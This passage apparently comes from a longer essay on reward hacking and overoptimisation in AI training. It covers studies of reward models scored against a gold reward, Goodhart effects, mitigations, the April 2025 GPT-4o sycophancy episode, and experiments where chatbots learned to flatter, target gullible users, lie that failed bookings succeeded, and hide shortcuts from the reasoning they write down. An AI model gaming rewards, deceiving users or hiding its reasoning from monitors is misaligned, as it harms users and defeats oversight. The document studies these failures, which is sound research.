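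Programs recognise acted expressions more accurately than natural ones, which is a serious problem for any system that learns from posed expressions. Hoque and Picard trained several programs to sort recordings into frustration, delight and neutral. The programs were right about 82% of the time on acted expressions but only 42% on natural ones. Guessing would be right about a third of the time.

The way a smile develops over time may help to distinguish delighted smiles from frustrated ones. In *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*, Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012) showed ten people 34 silent clips of smiles from the same students. The viewers recognised 84% of the delighted smiles but only 54% of the frustrated ones. A classifier that tracked the strength of each smile from second to second classified 92% of the smiles correctly, including every frustrated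 one.

This is encouraging because it suggests that a machine can find information in a face that people miss. But 34 clips is a very small sample. All the delighted smiles also came from people watching the same video of a laughing baby, and all the frustrated ones from people filling in the form. The delighted smiles lasted about 14 seconds on average and the frustrated ones about seven, possibly because a funny video can keep somebody smiling for longer than a form can. The classifier may therefore have partly learned to tell watching from typing, much as the network in the story about tanks learned to recognise the weather.

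In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the wider evidence on happiness and five other emotions. They concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. However, people often feel an emotion without making the expected face, and the same face can go with several emotions or with none. Someone who is scowling may just be concentrating. Barrett and colleagues also thought researchers had not documented well enough how expressions vary between cultures and situations.

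*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* reports the results of a later analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. The average correlation between the expected expression and a measure of the emotion was 0.31. On average, people made the expected expression in about 22% of the cases in which they felt the emotion. These averages cover all six emotions, so the figures for happiness alone may be higher or lower.

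Psychologists disagree about why expressions vary so much. Supporters of the basic-emotion view think each emotion has a typical expression, which people alter because of manners, self-control or culture. Others think expressions depend on what people are trying to do, so an angry person may scowl in one situation and laugh in another. The first view is more hopeful for someone designing a smile reward, because a machine could perhaps learn how manners change the typical expression and correct for them. If the second view is right, the machine has to understand the whole situation before it can learn much from the face.

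A pleasant feeling doesn't always produce a smile either. *More than just smiling* examined the expressions that go with 22 positive emotions. Eight had patterns that included smiling, nine had patterns that did not depend on it, such as raised eyebrows and chin for both gratitude and relief, and five had no particular pattern. Schadenfreude, or pleasure at somebody else's misfortune, had a distinctive smile. A machine that used smiles as its reward could easily miss a person's relief and count their schadenfreude as a success.

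### Faces made for a machine

If posed expressions are easier to read, a system might work better when people know it is tracking their expressions. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) investigated this in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. At a science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 trained a program to play a version of *Super Mario Bros* by pressing one key when it did well and another when it did badly. The analysis covers 498 of these visitors.

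The researchers divided the visitors into four groups. One group used only the keys. Another was told that the program would also learn from their faces, although it learned only from the keys. A third saw a leaderboard that compared their program with those of the friends and relatives training beside them, and a fourth had both the instruction and the leaderboard. A network later predicted which key a visitor had pressed from two seconds of video around each key press. It was right 66% of the time for the first group, 70% for the second, 73% for the third and 78% for the fourth, while guessing was right about half the time.

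Li and colleagues then retrained the game-playing program in a simulation, using the network's predictions in place of the key presses. For the first three groups, the program learned only a little better than from random feedback. For the fourth, it scored around 10 points, compared with around 20 when the simulation used the right key every time. This task was still easier than learning from faces in everyday life, because the network only had to interpret faces when a visitor had decided to give feedback.

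The best results therefore came from people who were competing and believed their expressions counted. But frowning on purpose to train a program is an explicit judgement, much like pressing a key. The network did worst with the first group, whose reactions were the most spontaneous.

The museum study also had trouble measuring success, because the game's score was only a proxy for what visitors wanted. After a while, they began teaching Mario more complicated behaviour, such as picking up mushrooms, which earned no points. Scores fell even when the program learned from correct key presses, although it may have been doing more of what the visitors wanted.

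### Conversations and brain signals

Some developers have combined facial expressions with explicit ratings. People often rate a conversation only once, at the end, which leaves it unclear which remarks they liked. *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (2024) uses a reward model to divide the overall rating among the remarks, and the listener's expressions influence the division. Each remark scores 1 if a classifier judges the listener's expression to be positive and 0 if not. This seems a sensible use of a weak signal, since the explicit rating still counts.

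*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) continues this work and includes sample replies from the different versions. In one conversation, someone mentions being paid for their opinions. The version trained without faces "blinks nervously" and agrees with them. The version trained with faces congratulates them warmly and says that expressing yourself in a fun way is the key to a happy life. One example is not evidence of a general pattern, but reward based on pleased faces could well favour encouragement, even when a person needs to hear something less pleasant.

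Other researchers measure brain activity. When people notice a mistake, their brains produce electrical signals called error-related potentials, which electrodes on the scalp can detect. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) describes an experiment that used decoded brain responses as the reward for a simulated robot arm. The arm had to pick up objects and put them elsewhere while avoiding obstacles. It learned much better than an arm that received only occasional rewards, and about as well as one that received a detailed reward for its progress.

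The electrical signals are brief and easily disturbed, so *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) looks at functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which uses light to follow changes in blood oxygen in the brain. The paper matches these changes to how well an agent is performing, and describes this as a first step towards training agents on them. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) trains a robot with these signals, using them to adjust its reward and to decide which past experiences it should learn from most. The robot learns from a limited set of recordings, not from a person watching it live.

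A brain signal is probably harder to fake out of politeness than a smile. But an error signal depends on the person noticing the error, so a robot can avoid triggering one either by doing the task properly or by making its mistakes where nobody sees them. OpenAI's robot hand, which only appeared to grasp objects, might well have produced no error signals in the people who approved of it.

### How much the systems could do

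Jaques, Cui, Zadok and their colleagues all got better results with people's expressions than without them. Their systems also had very few ways to raise the reward. Sketch RNN could only produce drawings of the kind it had already learned to make. The taxi could use its observers' faces only to choose among the six possible rankings of three objects, so at worst it could chase parked cars. The maze car chose from five steering angles and pursued predicted smiles, so there was no driver whose face it could affect.

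All three experiments therefore tested weak optimisation. A stronger test would let the sketching system produce any image and search for much longer against the same predictor, while people periodically reported whether they still liked the results. The system might find images that the predictor scored highly but nobody smiled at, or images that made people smile even though they would have preferred a good drawing of a cat.

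Jaques and colleagues suggested using reinforcement learning in future work, which might allow such a test. Until someone runs one, the experiment provides little support for their claim about safety, because a system that can only draw doodles has hardly any opportunity to act against human interests.

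## What happens as a reward model is optimised harder

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), three researchers at OpenAI, ran a stronger test of this kind on language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They searched harder and harder for answers that a fixed reward model scored highly, and checked at each stage whether the answers were still improving. Other researchers had often seen heavy optimisation make answers worse, but measuring the effect with human judges would have taken an enormous number of comparisons, so the OpenAI researchers used another reward model in place of the judges.

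### A model in place of people

Their stand-in was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI had trained it earlier on real human comparisons. The researchers treated its score as the truth and called it the gold reward. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same request, and the answer with the higher gold reward counted as the preferred one, which produced 100,000 comparisons. The researchers held back 10,000 of them for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

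They could then cheaply score any answer with both a proxy and the gold model. They set the scales so that the starting language model's answers averaged 0 and one unit of gold reward was one standard deviation.

They optimised against the proxies in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, as in RLHF but usually without the KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This does not change the language model itself, but the answers that the program keeps become less typical as n grows. Their KL divergence depends only on n:

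KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

### Where the gold reward peaks

As optimisation increased, the gold reward rose, levelled off and then fell. Simple formulas described the average curves well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, then

gold reward = d(a − b × d) for best-of-n sampling

gold reward = d(a − b × log d) for reinforcement learning

The number a determines how much the gold reward gains from optimisation at first, and b determines how strongly the curve bends downwards. Both depend on the proxy and the method. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to the start, because it gives an infinitely steep rise there.

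Gao and colleagues tried several formulas and kept these because they fitted the data, so a good fit alone is weak evidence for them. But they chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it accurately predicted the new results when they sampled up to 60,000 answers per request.

To illustrate the curve with made-up numbers, suppose that a = 1, b = 0.2, and the proxy score rises by 1.2 for each unit of d. In the experiments, proxy scores did eventually rise roughly linearly.

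| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Proxy score | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 2.28 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 1.16 |

The gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Choosing the best of four gives more than half of the peak gain. Beyond the peak, the proxy score keeps rising while the gold reward slowly falls. The gold reward would return to 0, the level of a randomly chosen answer, at about 200 billion answers.

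This is a much less severe failure than Yudkowsky's galaxy full of smiley faces. One reason is that best-of-n sampling can only choose among answers that the language model might have written anyway. Reinforcement learning can move the model much further from where it started, because each training step builds on the last.

The curves are averages over many requests, and single requests can deviate from them. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy's top answer out of ten was "A sponge" (proxy score 0.23, gold reward 0.48). Out of 100, its top answer was a description of a tornado (proxy score 0.90, gold reward −0.34). Out of 30,000, it was an answer about potholes (proxy score 0.95, gold reward 0.55). The gold model is also only a model of what people prefer, and it rated the pothole answer above "A sponge".

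### The size of the proxy, the data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards. The numbers *a* and *b* changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size, although *a* hardly changed for reinforcement learning. The researchers could therefore predict the peak gold reward for a proxy of a given size.

More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance at predicting which answer the gold model would prefer. Training on four times as many different comparisons improved the gold reward substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. Larger proxies needed about as many comparisons as smaller ones to reach the threshold. Gao and colleagues warned that this result contradicted other findings inside OpenAI and might be an accident of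 their setup.

When the researchers compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the larger one started with better answers and gained less from optimisation. Its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same, although the researchers had expected a larger model to exploit the proxy's flaws sooner. This result is mildly reassuring, but two sizes are not enough to establish a trend, and both models are small by the standards of 2026.

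Developers commonly rely on the KL penalty to control overoptimisation. In these experiments, the penalty made training settle earlier, but the gold reward at any given KL divergence was the same with or without it, so developers could have achieved the same thing by stopping sooner. Gao and colleagues thought the result might depend heavily on the training settings.

KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement. When the researchers compared the methods by proxy score instead, the curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

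The experiment leaves out any difference between the gold model and what people want. Human judges can approve of output that only looks right, as they did with OpenAI's robot hand, or that flatters them, as users of GPT-4o did in 2025. A proxy that matched the gold model perfectly would show no overoptimisation in this experiment but could still reward both kinds of output.

### Why the curve turns

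Error in a proxy doesn't have to make things worse, so the fall needs an explanation. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal.

1. Regressional effects occur because choosing high scores also means choosing errors that raise them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. Very tall players tend to be good, but few are as exceptional at basketball as they are in height.
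2. Extremal effects occur when optimisation reaches cases unlike those where people observed the link. For example, an instrument may measure ordinary winds accurately but read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.
3. Causal effects occur when somebody changes the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. A teacher who alters test scores does this, since the pupils have learned nothing more.
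4. Adversarial effects occur when somebody with different goals exploits the proxy. According to a story that may not be true, the British in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

These effects can occur together. The waiter who fills the restaurant with laughing gas makes customers smile without improving the meal, and he does it to get the bonus.

Regressional effects are unavoidable, but they cannot produce the fall by themselves. Suppose a proxy score is the gold reward plus an independent error that averages zero, and both follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Let m be the average gold reward, V its variance (the square of its standard deviation), and W the variance of the error. Among answers with a proxy score of s,

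expected gold reward = m + (s − m) × V/(V + W)

The fraction V/(V + W) is always positive, so a higher score always means a higher expected gold reward, but the gold reward rises by less than the score. If V is 1 and W is 0.2, the fraction is about 0.83. In the table, this kind of error alone would turn the proxy score of 3.80 at n = 60,000 into a gold reward of 3.16. The gold reward in the example is only 1.16, and the term containing b accounts for the other 2.00.

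Gao and colleagues attributed that loss mainly to extremal effects. For example, optimising a proxy with a length bias can produce answers longer than any in the training data, where extra length may stop helping or even do harm. Causal effects could also contribute. If informative answers tend to be long, padding an answer raises the proxy score without adding information. They did not expect adversarial effects, because their models were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

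The extremal explanation fits the finding that b shrank as the proxies grew, since a larger proxy may cope better with unfamiliar answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives much the same explanation. But Gao and colleagues inferred the cause from the shape of the curve and did not test it directly, for example by training a proxy on the unusual answers and checking whether the fall disappeared.

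According to *Embedded Agency*, regressional effects seem the easiest to overcome, because a designer who knows roughly how large the errors are can discount high scores accordingly. Extremal effects are harder to anticipate, because the proxy may work well until its relationship to what people want changes.

### Rare but enormous errors

The argument that regressional effects cannot cause a fall also relies on errors being normally distributed, which makes very large errors almost impossible. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied what happens when errors are heavy-tailed, so that very large ones are rare but do occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. Financial returns are a well-known example, with occasional gains and losses far larger than is typical.

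Suppose one answer in a million, perhaps a strange string of symbols, gets a proxy score 1,000 points too high. A language model could give such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behave exactly as before. Its average proxy score would rise by 10, but its KL divergence from the original model would be only about 0.08 nats, compared with 0.64 for choosing the best of four answers. A KL penalty would hardly discourage this, although 99% of the answers would be no better and the rest would be nonsense. If errors instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 1,000 would be so improbable that giving such answers 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats.

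Kwa and colleagues proved that if the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any KL limit, however small, some version of the language model meets both. If true quality is light-tailed, such a model may be no better than the original. But if the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty makes true quality rise without limit.

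The theorem shows that the bad versions exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Real reward models also may not have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of texts, some made of random tokens (the pieces of words that language models process) and some written by a language model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one set was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time would have required over 13 nats and raised the average score by only about 0.02.

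If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the gold reward should not fall, yet Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors depend on quality. Suppose a proxy scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes large errors, in both directions, on mediocre ones, so that its scores are right on average at every level of quality. The highest scores will still go almost entirely to mediocre answers with large upward errors, because these are much more common than answers that deserve such a score. However hard a system searches for high scores, it will keep finding mediocre answers.

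Kwa and colleagues also allow that OpenAI's reward models might have heavy tails even if the open ones do not, or that a better search would find extreme scores. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) concludes that proxy and goal even become negatively correlated among the top scores if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal. Choosing the very highest score is then worse than choosing one that is merely high.

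A developer can cap the reward to keep extreme errors from dominating, but this causes problems when outcomes really can be extreme. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one if its reward were capped.

### How far a set of comparisons can go

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. They ask how much M comparisons can improve a language model that may move at most K nats from where it started. In their simplified model, every possible answer has a gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and only a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any particular request. They prove that

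gain in gold reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here "min" means the smaller of the two quantities in the braces. The best of N random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, at most about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. Moving K nats is roughly like choosing the best of e^K answers, which limits the gain to σ√(2K). The data also limit the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given request. Even a perfect ranking of those answers could gain no more than choosing the best one.

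With 300,000 comparisons and an illustrative p of 0.001, about 600 of the compared answers are relevant. The limit is √(2 × ln 601), or about 3.6 standard deviations, and moving further than 6.4 nats cannot raise it. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to about 4.2. A limit of 5 would require about 134 million comparisons.

This puts a ceiling on the gold reward but does not explain why it falls. Their proof includes an ideal proxy that a system can optimise to any degree without lowering the expected gold reward. This proxy scores each answer by the average gold reward that someone with the comparisons should expect it to have, so an answer gets only an average score if the comparisons provide no information about it. Maximising this proxy therefore also maximises the expected gold reward. Trained networks evidently don't behave this way, since they give some unfamiliar answers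 very high scores. The fall therefore seems to come from how a network generalises beyond the data, not just from having too little data.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula in an updated version of the 2022 experiment. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then chose the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new requests. The highest gold reward they reached grew as the square root of the logarithm of M. For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99.2% of the variation between datasets, while growth in proportion to M explained 57.1%.

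The plain logarithm of M explained 99.0%, so that test could not really distinguish the two, because the logarithm only doubles over this range and the two curves have almost the same shape. The square root fitted significantly better for the larger proxies, and it also fitted well when random noise had changed about a third of the preferences. On either curve, each further improvement requires many times more data than the last. The experiments did not use human preferences or train a language model on the proxies, so they don't show whether the same relationship holds in ordinary RLHF.

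### A model that sounded like a lawyer

In a more extreme case, *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) describes training a language model with 8 billion parameters on yes-or-no legal questions. The model was rewarded for citing cases, using legal jargon and writing at length, but not for answering correctly. This proxy was a hand-written formula, not a learned reward model, though a learned model could easily pick up the same signs of quality.

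During training, the proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 7%. Accuracy fell because the model often ran out of room to answer. It had to finish each response with a line giving its answer, but responses were limited to 256 tokens and the reward for length continued beyond that limit. Responses grew until they reached the limit, and the share with an answer line fell from 90% to 11%.

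Sahoo and Shenk could not tell whether the model had also learned to avoid committing to an answer. Testing it with a higher length limit would help settle this. The model gave a clear answer to only about 35 of the questions and got 66% of those right, compared with 56% before training, but that is too few answers to show whether its legal reasoning had changed. They trained only one model, once. The result is a good example of a proxy rising while performance on the goal collapses, but the size of the collapse depends heavily on the length limit.

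To detect the problem, they had designed a separate score for how lawyerly a response looked, regardless of whether it was right. This score depended almost entirely on length, which training was already increasing, so it soon reached its maximum for nearly every response and could no longer distinguish between them. A measure meant to detect overoptimisation needs to rely on evidence the proxy doesn't use, such as whether the cited cases exist.

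### Stopping early and collecting new comparisons

The simplest remedy is to stop optimising near the peak. This requires some measure of the true goal, because the proxy score doesn't show when the peak has passed. With a chatbot, developers can ask people to compare its latest answers with earlier ones, which is expensive but needs far fewer judgements than scoring every answer during training.

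Developers can also use new comparisons to retrain the reward model, as Christiano and colleagues did. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If developers divide reinforcement learning into k equal rounds and train a new proxy for each, the final gold reward increases by

b × d × log k

With a = 1, b = 0.2 and d = 10, a single round gives a gold reward of about 5.4, while four rounds give about 8.2. The new comparisons reduce the loss from extremal effects, because people judge the unusual answers that the latest model produces, but they don't reduce regressional error. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues had not tested either assumption. It also cannot hold for an unlimited number of rounds, because the predicted reward would then grow without limit.

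### Ensembles and pessimism

Another approach is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores, for example by taking the average or the lowest. If only one model has a particular flaw, that flaw has less effect on the combined score. But models trained on the same comparisons often share flaws. If all of them have learned to give longer answers higher scores, combining them won't correct this. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation, including one whose title states that they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

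Pessimistic methods lower the reward wherever disagreement suggests it is uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) combines disagreement among several networks that estimate an action's value with disagreement among the people who rate it. In small grid worlds, this reduced cases of reward hacking (high scores earned in ways the designer did not want) by up to 93.6%. The method also worked in simulations of walking robots, and safety violations stayed close to zero when Singha added random noise to the ratings.

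The gains are large, but Singha simulated the raters and so also determined where they would disagree. The method assumes that the proxy's error grows as raters disagree more. This is plausible for situations that nobody has rated before, but less so for polite smiles or confident wrong answers, which could fool every rater in the same way.

### Training against many possible rewards

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) assume only that the true reward has some correlation r with the proxy in the situations that the starting system encounters. Many different reward functions meet this condition, and their method trains the agent to do as well as possible under whichever one is worst for it.

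They prove a lower limit on the agent's improvement. Let g be the gain in proxy reward and D the chi-squared divergence, which, like KL divergence, measures how far behaviour has moved from the starting point. If rewards are in standard deviations,

gain in true reward ≥ r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(D − g²)

Suppose r is 0.4 and the agent gains one standard deviation of proxy reward. If D is 1.1, the true reward must improve by at least 0.11. If D is 2, the true reward could fall by as much as 0.52. The agent is therefore safest when it achieves a given proxy gain with the smallest possible change in behaviour.

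The new method had better worst-case results than an earlier one that optimises a single proxy and penalises large changes in behaviour, and it remained competitive on the true reward. The tests included simulated traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-sugar management, as well as a language model. In the language-model test, an ensemble improved the true reward only slightly over the starting model and had a lower worst-case result than the new method.

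The guarantee depends on knowing the correlation r, which developers usually can't measure without knowing the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng tried several values and chose those that gave the best worst-case results. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for blood sugar. Setting r too low may make the agent needlessly cautious, while setting it too high may exclude the true reward from those the agent trains against. The correlation also provides no information about behaviour that the starting system never shows, so in theory the worst-case reward for such behaviour can be arbitrarily low. This discourages unfamiliar mistakes, but also improvements that require unfamiliar behaviour.

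## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

In the experiments on overoptimisation, researchers used a gold reward to tell when a proxy had stopped tracking the goal. A company that trains a chatbot on its users' approval has no such score. When users prefer the new answers, the company has to work out whether the answers are better or only more pleasant to read.

Sycophancy can make a chatbot's answers more pleasant without making them better. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses the term for AI models that "single-mindedly" pursue human approval, especially by flattering people or agreeing with them too readily. Researchers measure two main forms. In the first, a chatbot gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees, which a tester can check against the facts. In the second, it takes the user's side in a personal matter, such as a quarrel with a sister, where there is often no agreed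 answer to check against. *ELEPHANT* (2025) calls the second form social sycophancy and defines it as doing too much to protect the positive image that people want to have of themselves.

Systems learned misleading ways to win approval before chatbots became popular. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated hand that won people's approval by only appearing to grasp a ball. In 2019, Jaques and other researchers extended the idea of learning from smiles to text by rewarding a dialogue system for signs of positive sentiment in its users' messages. But users may write cheerful messages, just as they may smile, only to be polite.

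### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Over 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version flattered people noticeably more than the old one. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI watched the early usage for two days and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation, to limit the harm quickly. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then published two explanations, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and the much more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May.

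According to the second explanation, OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal affects how the trained model behaves.

The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

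Some made-up numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives the candid answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.88 to 0.66. If its share drops to 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.78 to 0.64, even though the primary signal's own scores haven't changed. Training starts to favour the flattering answer when the primary signal's share falls below about 56%, so a developer who changed the weights gradually might see little warning.

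### Why the tests did not stop the release

OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, programming, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | Users seemed to like the model |
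| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
| Tests for sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its release process | No result |

The user trial is weaker evidence than it looks because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the new reward came from. If users tend to approve of flattery, a model that flatters more will do well both in training and in the trial. The held-out photographs in the tank story had the same problem.

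The expert testers' impressions did not depend on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The testers did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some worried more about the change in tone and style. OpenAI chose to go with the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's personality or reliability block a release, even if a user trial looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early. It admitted that it had not announced the update because it expected the effects to be subtle, and said it would announce even small changes in future.

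### Known causes and likely ones

The two posts state as fact that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, that the model became more sycophantic, that the release process did not measure sycophancy, and that OpenAI released the update despite some testers' doubts.

OpenAI is less certain about what made the model sycophantic. In its first post, it attributed the model's overly supportive answers to too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, it gave a more tentative explanation, which it called an "early assessment". It said that each of the changes had looked beneficial separately, but that they "may have played a part" in combination. It thought user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, because users can sometimes favour more agreeable answers. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad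 effect.

Neither post reports the most direct test of the explanation, which would be to compare the model with one trained in the same way but without the thumbs reward. The episode is therefore strong evidence that users' approval can hide a serious fault during testing, but weaker evidence that rewarding approval caused the fault.

OpenAI corrected this failure quickly compared with the ones Yudkowsky imagined, because people could still tell the company that the model was behaving badly and the company could still replace it. Hibbard's agreement layer depended on the same conditions.

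### Singling out the users who can be fooled

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled experiment on training a chatbot with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developer had already trained to be safe. A language model played the users and rated each conversation. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process until the reward stopped rising. Their training method, KTO, needs only a good or bad label for each answer, so it suits the feedback that companies get free from their users.

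They chose four situations in which they expected trouble:

1. In conversations resembling therapy, users wanted to do something harmful and approved of answers that supported them.
2. In travel booking, the booking tool failed. Users could not see this and disliked hearing about an error.
3. In requests for advice, users were unsure about a harmful course of action. If they took it, they had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly.
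4. In political conversations, users approved of agreement with their opinions.

The original chatbot behaved well in nearly all of these situations, although it already agreed with users' politics quite often. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to encourage harmful plans, leave out their drawbacks and endorse extreme opinions. It also told users that failed bookings had succeeded. Other models of up to 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

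Williams and colleagues also tested a therapy chatbot on a mixed population, since it is unrealistic for every user to reward bad advice. Background information about each user suggested either that they were gullible and dependent on the chatbot or that they made their own decisions. Only the gullible users approved of harmful encouragement. Even when they made up 2% of the population, the chatbot learned to give them that encouragement while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

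If 20 of 1,000 users are gullible, a chatbot that gives everyone good advice pleases the other 980, and one that encourages everyone pleases only the 20. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart can please all 1,000. Training for approval therefore keeps favouring a chatbot that makes this distinction, even when few users are gullible and it already treats most people well. The researchers found that removing the word "gullible" did not prevent the targeting, because the chatbot could also use other differences in users' backgrounds.

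This makes the behaviour hard to find. The chatbots often scored about the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity after training as before. When 2% of users were exploitable, the scores before and after training did not differ. A general test contains few of the cues that set off the harmful behaviour, and an average over all users hides what happens to a few.

The researchers tried two remedies. They mixed in examples of safe behaviour, up to 75% of the training data, but this did little to reduce the harm and made the chatbot look better on the standard tests. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began to avoid a thumbs-down more subtly. It talked users out of their trips, for example by casting doubt on the weather at the destination.

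Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a similar side effect. In a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, the model used terms associated with shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Williams and colleagues also let the trained therapy chatbot write private notes before answering. In these notes, the chatbot almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, although the researchers had not rewarded any such notes during training. They warn that the notes may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so it is hard to say whether the chatbot had anything like an intention to manipulate.

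The biggest limitation is that no real person gave feedback. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they describe the advice task as unrealistic, so the experiment can't show how often real users would train a chatbot to behave this way. The 2% finding is more general, because it requires only that some users reward bad behaviour and that the chatbot can recognise them.

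### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested with real people whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. The researchers trained two models with about 7 billion parameters each. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs to solve algorithmic problems.

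They picked these tasks because they could check the results. For the reading questions, several people working without a time limit had agreed on the right answer. The programming problems came with an average of 34 unit tests each. A unit test runs a program on one input and compares the output with the correct one.

The researchers trained the models on signals that were easier to collect than direct human feedback. For the reading task, they tried one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest unit tests. This was similar to how people had checked programs in a pilot study, where they ran only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The reward's correlation with human judgements was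 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between different people's judgements (0.63).

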